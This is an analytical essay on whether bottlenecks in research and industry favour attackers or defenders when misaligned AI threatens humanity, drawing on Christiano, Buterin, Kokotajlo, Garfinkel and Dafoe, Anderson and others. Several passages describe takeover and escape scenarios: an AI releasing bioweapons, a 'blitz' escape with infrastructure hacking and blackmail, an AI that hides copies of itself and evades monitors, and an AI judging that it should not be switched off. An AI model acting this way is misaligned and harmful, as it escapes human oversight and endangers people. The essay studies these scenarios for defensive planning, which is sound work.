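Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He worries most about alignment. If people can't make AI systems pursue human goals, building a very capable AI serves the AI's goals instead of theirs. Goals that are easy to check, such as a growing bank balance, may also be easier to train into a system than whatever people would want after long thought. Bottlenecks make this problem neither better nor worse if they slow alignment research exactly as much as other AI research.

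Bottlenecks could worsen a related problem that Christiano raised in the discussion below his post. People may give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. If they hand over 2% of what they hold each year, they keep about 90% of it after five years but only 74% after fifteen. A threefold slowdown in everything except these mistakes would therefore leave people with considerably less.

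Human fragility is another problem. A misaligned AI can threaten people with a plague that wouldn't harm computers, and people can't make the same threat back. Physical bottlenecks worsen this problem when they delay vaccines and air filters. But they also ease it when they slow robotics, because that would prolong the AI's need for people to run power stations and replace broken machines. While it depends on people for this work, it can't kill them without endangering itself.

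A reckless minority can also take gambles that a careful majority would refuse. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of doubling an AI's 1% share and a 10% chance of destroying everything. An AI that cares only about its expected share should accept, since that would rise from 1% to 1.8%. People with the other 99% could gain at most one percentage point and would run a 10% risk of losing everything. Christiano doesn't think accidents of this kind matter much, because killing everyone on purpose seems far easier. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied in the comments on Christiano's post that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

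Bottlenecks leave this risk alone if each new technology tempts someone to gamble once, and worsen it if the temptation returns every year.

Coordination is probably where slowness helps people most. Simple goals are easier to unite around than complicated ones, so a misaligned AI's copies might cooperate while people argued about what they wanted. Taylor's proof requires the members of each of the 99 groups to act together as well as the AI's copies do, but it doesn't require the groups to cooperate with one another. If they also cooperate, people can do better than 99%. As Christiano points out, a majority can stop a minority, for instance by shutting the AI down, although laws may limit what defenders can do. Treaties and joint inspections move at a human pace, so bottlenecks that slow AI make coordination less of a problem. They don't help if the AI stays hidden, because people then don't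 know they need to coordinate.

Finally, people care about more than long-run influence. They spend money on holidays and hospitals that an AI with a single goal would invest. Suppose the AI therefore doubles its resources every two years, while people double theirs every four. Starting with 1% of resources, the AI overtakes people after about 27 years. If bottlenecks make both doubling times twice as long, this takes 53 years. The AI still overtakes people if these growth rates hold, but a generation later, and in that time people might notice the trend and start investing more.

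Christiano suggests that an AI's greater concern for the long term may give it only a one-time advantage, after which strategy-stealing works as before. Wei Dai replies that a one-time advantage could still deprive people of much of the value of the future.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai's main objection is that human mistakes would hold back the kind of AI that Christiano wants people to use. Such an AI would be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, and it would serve their short-term preferences instead of optimizing for a fixed picture of the future. Because it defers to people even when they are wrong, it will do worse than an AI that plans expertly toward its own goal, especially if that AI can exploit their mistakes. For example, people can't copy a subtle strategy if they fail to understand it.

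Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something closer to "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits, rather than an instruction like "start a car company." Within that instruction to make money, the AI can use everything it knows about gaining influence, including strategies its owner would never have found. It can get into a good position first and ask the owner later what to do with it.

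Wei Dai suspected that the argument used the same phrase to mean both narrow preferences, which make an AI look safe because its owner can follow what it is doing, and broad preferences, which make it look competitive. Christiano explained that he meant what people would prefer on reflection, and that the narrower systems in his earlier writing were steps in training, not the AI people would finally use. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes safety depend on the AI correctly judging what people would want if they thought longer. Wei Dai noted that such an AI might conclude that its owner, on reflection, would not want it switched off. Christiano accepted that people might want to enforce the off switch anyway, as a precaution.

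Slower progress eases one part of this difficulty. If people need a week to approve each of their own AI's proposals, they fall steadily behind a misaligned AI that finds a better strategy every day. That delay matters much less if bottlenecks reduce the pace to one new strategy a month. But if a strategy is beyond human understanding, people can't evaluate it however long they have, and they have to choose between trusting their AI and doing without the strategy.

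### When both sides get the technology

In some accounts of AI takeover, the attacker has far better technology while the defenders have roughly what they have now. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has two endings. In one, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray and kills almost everyone.

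In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities barely change. Yet *AI 2027* also predicts cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and Buterin argues that people in a world with that much medical progress would have better protection against disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

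These defenses don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a good chance of partly failing. But Buterin sets three conditions: the AI must not control every local security force, be able to hack all the defenses at once, or have persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless.

Buterin's objection also applies to those who expect slow progress. If slow construction and scarce equipment stop an AI from covering the countryside with factories, they also delay the defenders' filters and sensors. But he still thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in 10 years than in 3, and less dangerous still in 30, because civilization would have more time to prepare.

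Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that there would be a separate defensive side. He imagines that by 2028 the leading AI companies have bought, merged with or crushed their competitors. Almost all new technology then comes from misaligned AI systems that work together. These systems could develop many impressive defenses but leave out the few that would stop them. In the discussion below the post, Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, suggests that company staff could ask human experts for the best defensive projects and see whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo expects the staff to disagree about whether an omission proved bad intent.

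Kokotajlo also fears that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making their systems safe would delay them by more than three months. Davidson replies that both a takeover and the spread of physical defenses would take years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable.

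Slower progress strengthens Davidson's reply only if the gap stays at six months. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every four months, a six-month lead is a 2.8-fold advantage. If it doubles every eight months, the same lead is a 1.7-fold advantage. But a symmetric slowdown also delays the pursuers, which stretches the lead to twelve months and leaves the capability advantage unchanged at 2.8-fold.

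Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. He disagrees with Buterin mainly about who would control the AI that builds it. The symmetry argument has some force if powerful AI remains spread among many actors and some of it is aligned, but if all the best systems are misaligned, slowing everyone equally leaves those systems ahead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would build defenses in time even if they could. He asks why no one had already built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis by the time cases appeared. This is only one example, and the harm was far smaller than the one in dispute, but it counts against the idea that every harmful use of AI will automatically be matched by a defensive one.

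### Has the balance moved before?

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that past technological revolutions left the offense-defense balance where it was. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per capita swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to air strikes. If the paper is right, there is less reason to think that the speed of the next technological revolution matters to the balance.

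Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore makes the attacker more vulnerable too.

Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that war deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. When defense has the advantage, wars can drag on and kill more people, as in the First World War. Losses to hackers are also a poor measure. People put their shops and bank accounts online partly because encryption made it safe, so a large gain for defenders may lead to more activity online with the same share of crime. The evidence from sequencing covers only a few years of cheap sequencing.

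A balance that is stable on average over the long run would not protect everyone in the meantime. Cullen points out that many states have conquered or wiped out others during a temporary advantage, and any later return to the normal balance did not help the losers. A misaligned AI would need only one such period, and a symmetric slowdown would make that period longer.

Human wars are also a poor guide to an attacker that doesn't need a habitable Earth. A human conqueror usually wants farmland, cities and people to tax, and his soldiers need breathable air. Cullen gives the example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere. People would need sealed habitats to survive, and most would probably die before they had them, while an AI that no longer depended on human labor might suffer little harm. Tabarrok's explanation fails in this case because the attacker needs almost no protection from its own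 weapon. It fits better while people still maintain the machines the AI runs on, so human wars are more informative about that period than about the one after it.

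## The case that bottlenecks hold back defenders more

Bottlenecks slow both sides equally, and so preserve the balance between them, only while both depend on the same scarce inputs. Defenders may depend on these inputs more. They may still be looking for countermeasures when the attacker already has everything it needs. They also have to cover many openings, while an attacker needs only one, and they need permission for actions an attacker can take without it.

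### An attacker that needs nothing new

Suppose an AI system can already shut down a country's power grid, and finding a countermeasure will take a year of research. If a bottleneck makes all research take three times as long, the grid stays exposed for three years instead of one. The bottleneck doesn't delay the AI's attack, because the attack requires no further research.

The same bottleneck would have helped defenders before that point. If the AI were two years of research away from being able to attack, and the countermeasure one year away, a threefold slowdown would extend the defenders' lead from one year to three. So it matters a great deal when the slowdown begins, and the one Thorstad predicts may begin only after AI can do the damage.

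*AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with human-level ability could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and acted together. They wouldn't need new discoveries, so a shortage of ideas would not stop them, though a shortage of chips might, since every copy needs hardware to run on.

An AI might also attack early, with whatever already exists. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) describe a "blitz" by a system that hacks better than any person but plans only about as well as a person. It escapes during or shortly after development and attacks power, finance and communications. It might also try to get someone to synthesize a known pathogen, or blackmail people. It would try to survive in the chaos and later pay or threaten people into building robots for it. A careful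 AI would wait for better odds, but one that expects its developers to replace it within months may prefer a poor chance to none, a point otto.barten and Martin take from the philosopher Toby Ord. If slower progress kept each model in service for years, the model would have less reason to hurry, which would probably mean fewer reckless attacks and also fewer early warnings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that the speed of progress doesn't affect the outcome. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They do think AI could improve suddenly after crossing a threshold, as happens in other systems. A nuclear reaction that would otherwise die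 out runs away once each neutron produces slightly more than one other. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains made three or four times larger, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such thresholds a reason to act soon, since nobody knows where they are, but their conclusion that everyone dies doesn't depend on them.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks refuting the intelligence explosion refutes the danger. But it does not show that extra decades would be useless, because that depends on what people do with them. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Slower progress allows more time before that system is built, and work done in that time could change the answers to the first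 two questions. Speed would be irrelevant only if no realistic amount of time were enough to prepare, which is a much stronger claim than that AI will eventually surpass people.

Defenders can also raise the level of capability an attacker needs. An AI that could infect a city through the air today might fail once buildings had good filters, and it would then need to do more research. Many defenses need no research, since utilities already know how to stock spare transformers and hospitals know how to keep copies of their records offline. A research bottleneck doesn't slow these defenders, though a shortage of factories or technicians does.

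How much research an attacker would still have to do is mostly unknown. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a technology, assuming AI workers that can replace any remote employee, and estimating how long they would take to develop it or what resources they would need. Almost nobody is making such estimates, according to Epoch AI. If taking over the world required molecular machines that no one yet knows how to build, the attacker could spend years in laboratories under the same bottlenecks as everyone else, but it could skip those years if a known virus were enough.

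### One opening against many

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the result of a group's efforts sometimes depends on the worst or best effort rather than the total. Protecting a low-lying island where each family maintains its own stretch of dike is a weakest-link task, because the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. When several laboratories look for the same vaccine, only the best result counts, so the search is a best-shot task.

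Breaking into computers is usually closer to a best-shot task, since one success is enough even if 999 other attempts fail. Protecting a thousand companies from an intruder who would accept any of them is a weakest-link task. Some defensive work is also best-shot, such as working out how to repair a flaw, because one team can do it and everyone else can copy the repair. But thousands of clinics and power stations then have to install it, which is a weakest-link task. A shortage of ideas therefore affects both sides similarly, since each waits for its best researchers, while a shortage of technicians mainly hurts defenders.

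In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson shows how large an advantage an attacker can have when he needs only one opening. Suppose a large program such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to get a list of informers from a British Army computer. Because he has a day job, he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

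After a year, Paddy has found one bug. Anderson writes that Brian has found 100,000, which gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high. On Anderson's assumptions, a tester finds one bug per thousand hours, so Brian finds about 10,000 bugs in 10,000,000 hours and has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. To have a 90% chance, he would need about 2.3 billion hours, or 230 years at his present rate.

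Now suppose a bottleneck cuts both men's testing to a tenth. Paddy needs ten years to find a bug, by which time Brian has put in the same 10,000,000 hours as before, so his chance of having found it is still 1%. Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have many openings to cover, but a slowdown adds to that disadvantage only if it affects them more than attackers. For example, if computers for testing became so scarce that nobody could get more than a million hours a year, Brian would lose nine-tenths of his testing and Paddy would lose none. Brian's chance would fall to 0.1%. In this example, scarcity hurts the defender more because he needs more computer time.

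Anderson considered three things that might help Brian. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy just needs a hundred helpers, or other attackers to swap bugs with. A single fix, such as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), might remove a large class of bugs at once. Or engineers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make life harder for the outside developers they want to attract. A research bottleneck could delay either of the last two remedies, and Paddy could keep finding bugs in the old way while Brian waited.

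The calculation also assumes that different testers find different bugs. If attackers and defenders search with similar AI systems, they may tend to find the same bugs, and Brian's ten-thousandfold advantage in hours would help him much more, though he would still have to get the repairs installed in time.

Defenders do have one advantage on weakest-link tasks. Anyone who skimps on their part lowers the protection for everybody, including themselves, so theory predicts that people will leave less of the work to others than they do on best-shot tasks. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern experimentally.

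In computer security, however, the person responsible for the weak link is often not the one harmed. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using them to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Changing who pays for the damage can help. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Some of the defenders' weakness therefore comes from bad incentives, which neither faster nor slower research would change.

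### Chains and layers

Security experts often say that attackers need to find just one flaw while defenders have to be perfect. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that this treats finding and fixing bugs as a security team's only job and anything short of perfection as worthless. After intruders get in, the team can still detect them, limit what they reach and remove them. Gaynor also warns that a team that prepares for amateurs will fare badly against Russian military intelligence. Defenders who plan for this year's AI could be similarly unprepared for more capable systems.

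An attacker who has to do several things in a row also has a weakest link. Suppose an AI must escape from its test environment, find computers to run on, obtain money and so on, ten steps in all, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. If one failure stops the attack and the steps are independent, all ten succeed only 11% of the time:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Suppose instead that the attacker needs any one of ten openings, and defenders close each with 99% reliability. All ten hold 90% of the time:

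0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the defenders have a thousand openings instead of ten, their chance of holding all of them falls to about 0.004%. If the attacker can try each step twice, each succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance that the whole attack works rises from 11% to 66%. The steps may also not be independent, since an AI clever enough for the first nine is probably clever enough for the tenth. In the extreme case, where success at the first step guarantees success at the rest, the whole attack works 80% of the time.

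Slower progress gives an attacker more time to try again after a failed attempt, but it also gives defenders more time to learn from that attempt. This favors defenders if they notice the failed attempts; otherwise, it favors the attacker.

otto.barten and Martin build their plan for defense on such chains. In what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, every layer of protection has holes, but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. In their invented example, a logistics AI passes its alignment tests, then hides copies of its core processes in ancillary systems and exploits weaknesses in the control systems of partner warehouses. Security monitors spot unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitoring system notices that the AI is using too much computing power, and people cut it off from the network before it can do more. The story shows how the layers would work together,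 though of course its writers decided that they would.

They also state a limit on this kind of defense, which they call the single domain theorem. If winning in one domain is enough for takeover and the attacker can win there, the defense fails no matter how well people have protected other domains, such as banking. Their example is an AI that persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless people obey.

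This is logically hard to dispute, because "sufficient for takeover" already means that nothing else can stop the attacker, but whether any single domain is sufficient is disputed. The AI in otto.barten and Martin's example has to escape, persuade someone, operate the weapon and make its threat credible, and defenders could stop it at any of these steps. They acknowledge that it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in one domain, though they think a sufficiently deadly biological weapon might be enough. They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in hacking, but call these estimates speculative.

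Still, the theorem implies that a bottleneck holding up one defense can undo the benefit of all the others if that defense covers a sufficient domain. For example, ten years of excellent work on software would not help against a plague if the vaccine factories were never built.

In a comment on the post, Seth Herd says such defenses would work against AI near human level but not against systems that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He therefore regards them as a stopgap that improves safety for months to years. If bottlenecks kept AI near human level for decades, the stopgap would last much longer.

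### Permission

A security lecture from the University of Twente repeats a list of attackers' advantages from the textbook *Writing Secure Code*. The last is that defenders must play by the rules while attackers can play dirty. A defender who repairs a hospital's computers tests the repair first because the hospital has to keep running, whereas an attacker doesn't care if his program crashes the machines.

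An AI that defends people would be under similar constraints. otto.barten and Martin point out that if it follows its owners' wishes, it has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A misaligned AI can hire people with stolen money and spread to any server it can break into. What the defensive AI may do depends on whom it works for. A private security company has few legal powers beyond its clients' own computers. The police have more, but they have to wait until someone breaks a law and can act only in their own territory. An army or a secret service can operate abroad, at the risk of starting a war. The owner of the dangerous AI may also object, either because he doesn't believe it is dangerous or because he wants it to take over.

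Legislators could give defensive AI more freedom, but that might be dangerous. For example, vaccines that spread from person to person would depend less on factories and clinics, but people would receive them without consenting. otto.barten and Martin list the legality and public acceptance of such vaccines among the main uncertainties in biological defense.

Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many situations powerful, well-behaved AGI would fail to protect people from out-of-control AGI. Attack may be easier than defense, defenders have limited resources, and people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The remaining options he describes are drastic ones, namely forcibly preventing anyone from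 building AGI, relying on friendly AGI that people can no longer correct, or building an enormous defense after a first catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, partly because responsible people are reluctant to use AGI aggressively.

If Byrnes is right, defenders are in trouble, but bottlenecks don't necessarily make it worse. Suppose a new attack and its countermeasure each take 6 months of AI-driven research, and the countermeasure then needs 12 months of testing, licensing and persuasion. The attack is ready after 6 months and the defense after 18. If bottlenecks make research take three times as long, the attack is ready after 18 months and the defense after 30. The defenders are 12 months behind in both cases, but when research is slower, AI makes only a third as much progress during those 12 months. The need for permission is therefore a reason to welcome research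 bottlenecks, but also a reason to fear shortages of what permission requires, such as test sites, inspectors or volunteers for medical trials. If those shortages extend the 12 months to 36, they delay the defense by two years without delaying the attack.

Acting within the law also brings advantages. As otto.barten and Martin acknowledge, defenders may be able to spend money openly, call on the authorities and speak to the public with some credibility. An AI in hiding gives up most of this. The distrust that troubles Byrnes also applies to misaligned AI. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* discusses the objection that superhuman AI might remain under human control because it lacks rights, wealth and power, in part because people don't trust it. According to the post, this may be possible if AI progresses slowly, but it would depend on institutions and most likely on other AIs. This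 condition is demanding, because people would have to keep withholding power for as long as the systems were dangerous, even from systems that had behaved well and earned their owners a lot of money.

A takeover might not require breaking the law. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a world with smooth progress and reasonably good defensive technology, where the AIs are more or less aligned or under control at first and the Earth is a protected zone. The AIs respect something like property rights, but they do business in ways that ordinary people are too slow to take part in. The post still predicts, though not with certainty, that ordinary humans and most of their interests will die out within a few decades. Police who can act only against crimes would have no grounds to intervene. Slower progress might give legislators time to change the rules, but only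 if they saw a reason to while business was going well.

### Damage, control and survival

The case that bottlenecks favor the attacker is strongest when the attacker's goal is narrow. An attacker whose only goal is to cause damage needs to get through once, in one place, and does not have to hold anything afterwards. If it can already do this, scarcity barely slows it, while the defenders still have to be ready everywhere and all the time.

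Seizing control is a larger task. An AI that takes over a country's computer networks also has to defend itself, like the invaders and hackers in Tabarrok's argument, and people then need to find only one opening. If it rules by threats, it has to keep them credible for years. In the other scenario that otto.barten and Martin describe, an AI gains power by making itself useful, so it needs people to trust it with money, factories and perhaps weapons before it strikes. While it waits, it needs permission as much as any defender does, and developers may replace it.

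Surviving without humans is harder still. It is a weakest-link task for the attacker, because the AI fails if it loses any essential part of its supply chain, such as electricity or new chips, for long enough. The shortages of factories and skilled labor that delay vaccines would also delay the robots the AI needs to replace people.

Most of the goals that people worry about in misaligned AI can't be achieved by destruction alone. A system whose goal is to get money or computers, or to prove some theorem, gains nothing from a ruined world in which it soon stops running. So the argument that bottlenecks favor attackers applies best to people who use AI to kill, and less well to an AI with plans for the distant future. But otto.barten and Martin expect that early misaligned systems might be overconfident or understand their situation poorly. An AI that wrongly believed it could manage without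 people might kill most of them before the power failed and it shut down.

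## What models of attack and defense say about equal and unequal slowdowns

In Anderson's example, Paddy and Brian work the same hours every year, but AI is raising what both sides of such a contest can do. A slowdown changes how fast their capabilities grow, so which side it helps depends on which side the growth helps. The growth may help one side early on and the other side later.

### How growth on both sides changes the balance

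Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe a conflict by a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

expected success = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is what the attacker invests and *D* what the defender invests, in dollars, soldiers or hours of testing. Success might mean territory captured or computers broken into. Older definitions of the offense-defense balance often assumed that only the ratio of the investments mattered. If $3 million of attack just overcame $1 million of defense, then $6 million would just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the amounts. One of their two measures is the ratio-for-success:

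ratio-for-success = *D* ÷ (the smallest *A* that brings the attacker a chosen level of success)

Because the defender's spending is on top, a high value favors the attacker. (A balance with the attacker's cost on top runs the other way.)

They illustrate the idea with a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army exploited the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, the defense might have done better.

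In their model of an invasion, equal growth in both armies first helps the attacker and then the defender. The defender has ten places to guard and doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers to break through at a place, and only one of his divisions can usefully fight there, so he sends any others to different places. If each side has one division, the attacker's division faces a tenth of a division, loses twice that number, and gets 0.8 of a division through. With two or three divisions on each side, a total of 1.2 get through. With four, the total falls to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because half a division now guards every place.

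Garfinkel and Dafoe call the attacker's early advantage "gap exploitation", in which the attacker finds places that the defender has covered thinly. The later reversal is "defensive saturation", which occurs when the defender has covered nearly everything. Together they produce "offensive-then-defensive scaling", in which growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

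Saturation isn't always possible. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 90% of the time. On average, a salvo of ten missiles lands one hit and a salvo of a hundred lands ten. Adding missiles on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker, unless the ship can fill the whole sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, but they think swarms of defensive drones might. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their paper is not evidence that biological defense would eventually catch up.

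Their model also doesn't represent time, since each conflict is a single round in which both sides use everything they have. But they argue that better technology acts like a larger investment, because a better tool finds more flaws for the same money. If so, slower progress means both sides move along the same curve more slowly.

### A hundred flaws

In the software version, the attacker wants zero-days, flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If a system contains *N* flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then, until either side has found them all:

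expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

This is the number of flaws the attacker finds times the share the defender has missed. It assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that the number of flaws each side finds is proportional to its effort.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker keeps the flaws that he finds and the defenders miss, which number 100*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.1 he finds ten, and the defenders have probably found one of those, which leaves nine. In the second row of the table, defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before the attacker can use them, so he keeps 100*p*(1 − 0.5*p*).

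| Flaws the attacker can use | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders repair everything they find | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Defenders repair half of it in time | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

In the top row, growth favors the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and the defender after that. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because they rarely find the ones attackers have found. In this model, his argument holds only when *p* is small.

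In the bottom row, the turn toward defense never comes. If defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find, the attacker's stock of usable flaws peaks when each side has found a share *p* = 1/(2*r*) of all flaws, so it starts to fall only if *r* is above one half. With *r* at 0.8, the stock peaks at 31 flaws, when each side has found about 63%. The attacker can still use 20 when both sides have found everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula omits flaws that are known but unrepaired because it counts only zero-days, which the defender hasn't found.

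Even with perfect repair, systems are still far from safe when the balance begins to turn toward defense. To find one zero-day on average, the attacker needs one-ninth of the defender's effort when defenders have found 10 flaws, one twenty-fifth when they have found 50, and one-ninth again when they have found 90. The attacker needs roughly equal effort only when defenders have found 99. An attacker who needs only one opening is almost certain to have one at *p* = 0.9, and still has a 63% chance at *p* = 0.99.

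### Slowing down along the curve

Suppose *p* rises by ten percentage points a year on both sides, and defenders repair every flaw they find. The attacker then has more than 20 usable flaws while *p* is between about 0.28 and 0.72, a period of about four and a half years. If bottlenecks slow both sides equally, by a factor of three, they extend this period, when the attacker is strongest, to more than thirteen years.

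The slowdown has also lengthened the quieter period before that, from about three years to eight. Defenders benefit if they use those years to replace old software or separate critical systems from the internet. If the slowdown begins only when *p* has reached 0.5, the quieter period is already over, and the attacker's stock takes twelve years instead of four to fall back to nine flaws.

A bottleneck might also stop progress altogether. The attacker would then have nine flaws indefinitely if both sides got stuck at *p* = 0.1, or 25 if they got stuck at 0.5. In either case, the defensive stage would never arrive.

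We can also ask how a slowdown would change the attacker's stock of flaws by a given date. In the next table, "halved" means that a side has found half as many flaws by that date as it would have without the slowdown.

| Share each side would have found | No slowdown | Both halved | Only defenders halved | Only attackers halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
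| 90% | 9 | 24.75 | 49.5 | 4.5 |

Halving both sides' speed helps defenders in the first two rows but hurts them badly in the last, where it moves them from near saturation back to the middle of the curve. Slowing only the defenders hurts them in every row, but the loss is only half a flaw in the first row, where they have found very little, and more than 40 in the last.

Poor repair changes this result. If defenders repair only half of what they find, halving both sides' discovery rates reduces the attacker's stock even in the last row, from 49.5 to about 35. Incomplete repair prevents the shift toward defense, so there is no longer a reason to prefer faster discovery in that case. If repair crews work at a human pace, they may also repair more than half of a smaller backlog, which further favors slower discovery.

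Nobody knows where on the curve most software is. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, lists the number of flaws and how easily AI can find them among the unknowns that will decide who gains. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong forum post, offers an explicit guess that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. If that is right, the reviewed code is already past the peak and its defenders should want to continue quickly, while code that nobody has examined with AI may still be near the start of the curve.

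### Do the finds overlap, and do the flaws run out?

The two sides may find many of the same flaws if they search with similar AI systems, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender. If defenders were certain to find half of the flaws an attacker found, and their chances of finding the other half didn't depend on his search, his stock of flaws they had missed would halve at every point on the curve. An attacker can reduce the overlap by searching where defenders haven't looked. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes attackers doing this with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program random variations of its input.

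Whether flaws run out at all is doubtful. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the rate at which a tester finds flaws as falling over time *t*:

rate of discovery = *C* × *t*^(−α)

*C* sets the initial speed, and α measures how quickly the easy-to-find flaws run out. If α is above 1, the total levels off. Simple fuzzers had α values between 2 and 4, so they found nearly all the flaws they could within months. For people who report flaws to companies for payment, the combined value was about 0.4. At that value, doubling the search still finds about 50% more flaws, and the total shows no sign of leveling off. The number of flaws must be finite, but if the supply lasts for decades, defenders may never get near saturation.

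The kind of bottleneck matters. Lohn and Jackson argue that a faster tester helps defenders clean up a program before release, while a more creative one may keep finding new flaws for everybody. If ideas became scarce while computers stayed cheap, testing would get faster without getting more creative, and defenders could find every flaw such tools can detect. A shortage of chips with a steady supply of new ideas would have the opposite effect. Neither paper discusses bottlenecks of this kind, so this is only an inference from the formula.

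Companies also keep writing software with new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a firm that keeps gaining new hidden flaws and whose repair teams have limited capacity. When reports arrive faster than the teams can handle them, the teams get worse at picking out the urgent ones and known flaws stay open, so finding flaws faster is not enough to protect the firm.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve also assumes that the defender makes some effort. If *D* is zero, the attacker keeps everything he finds. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many companies are close to making no effort because they have never thought themselves worth attacking. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such companies tend to wait for a successful attack before spending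 more, so slower progress alone does little to protect them.

### Queues

Limited repair capacity makes small inequalities between the two sides matter more. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats repair as a queue. If 100 flaws a week join the queue and teams can repair 110, the spare capacity is 10 a week, and in this model the average flaw takes a tenth of a week to be repaired, including both the wait and the work. A 5% cut in repair capacity reduces the spare capacity to 4.5, which more than doubles the average time. With a 10% cut, the queue grows forever. If the arrival of flaws also slows by 5%, a 5% cut in repair capacity leaves a spare capacity of 9.5, and the average time rises by only about 5%.

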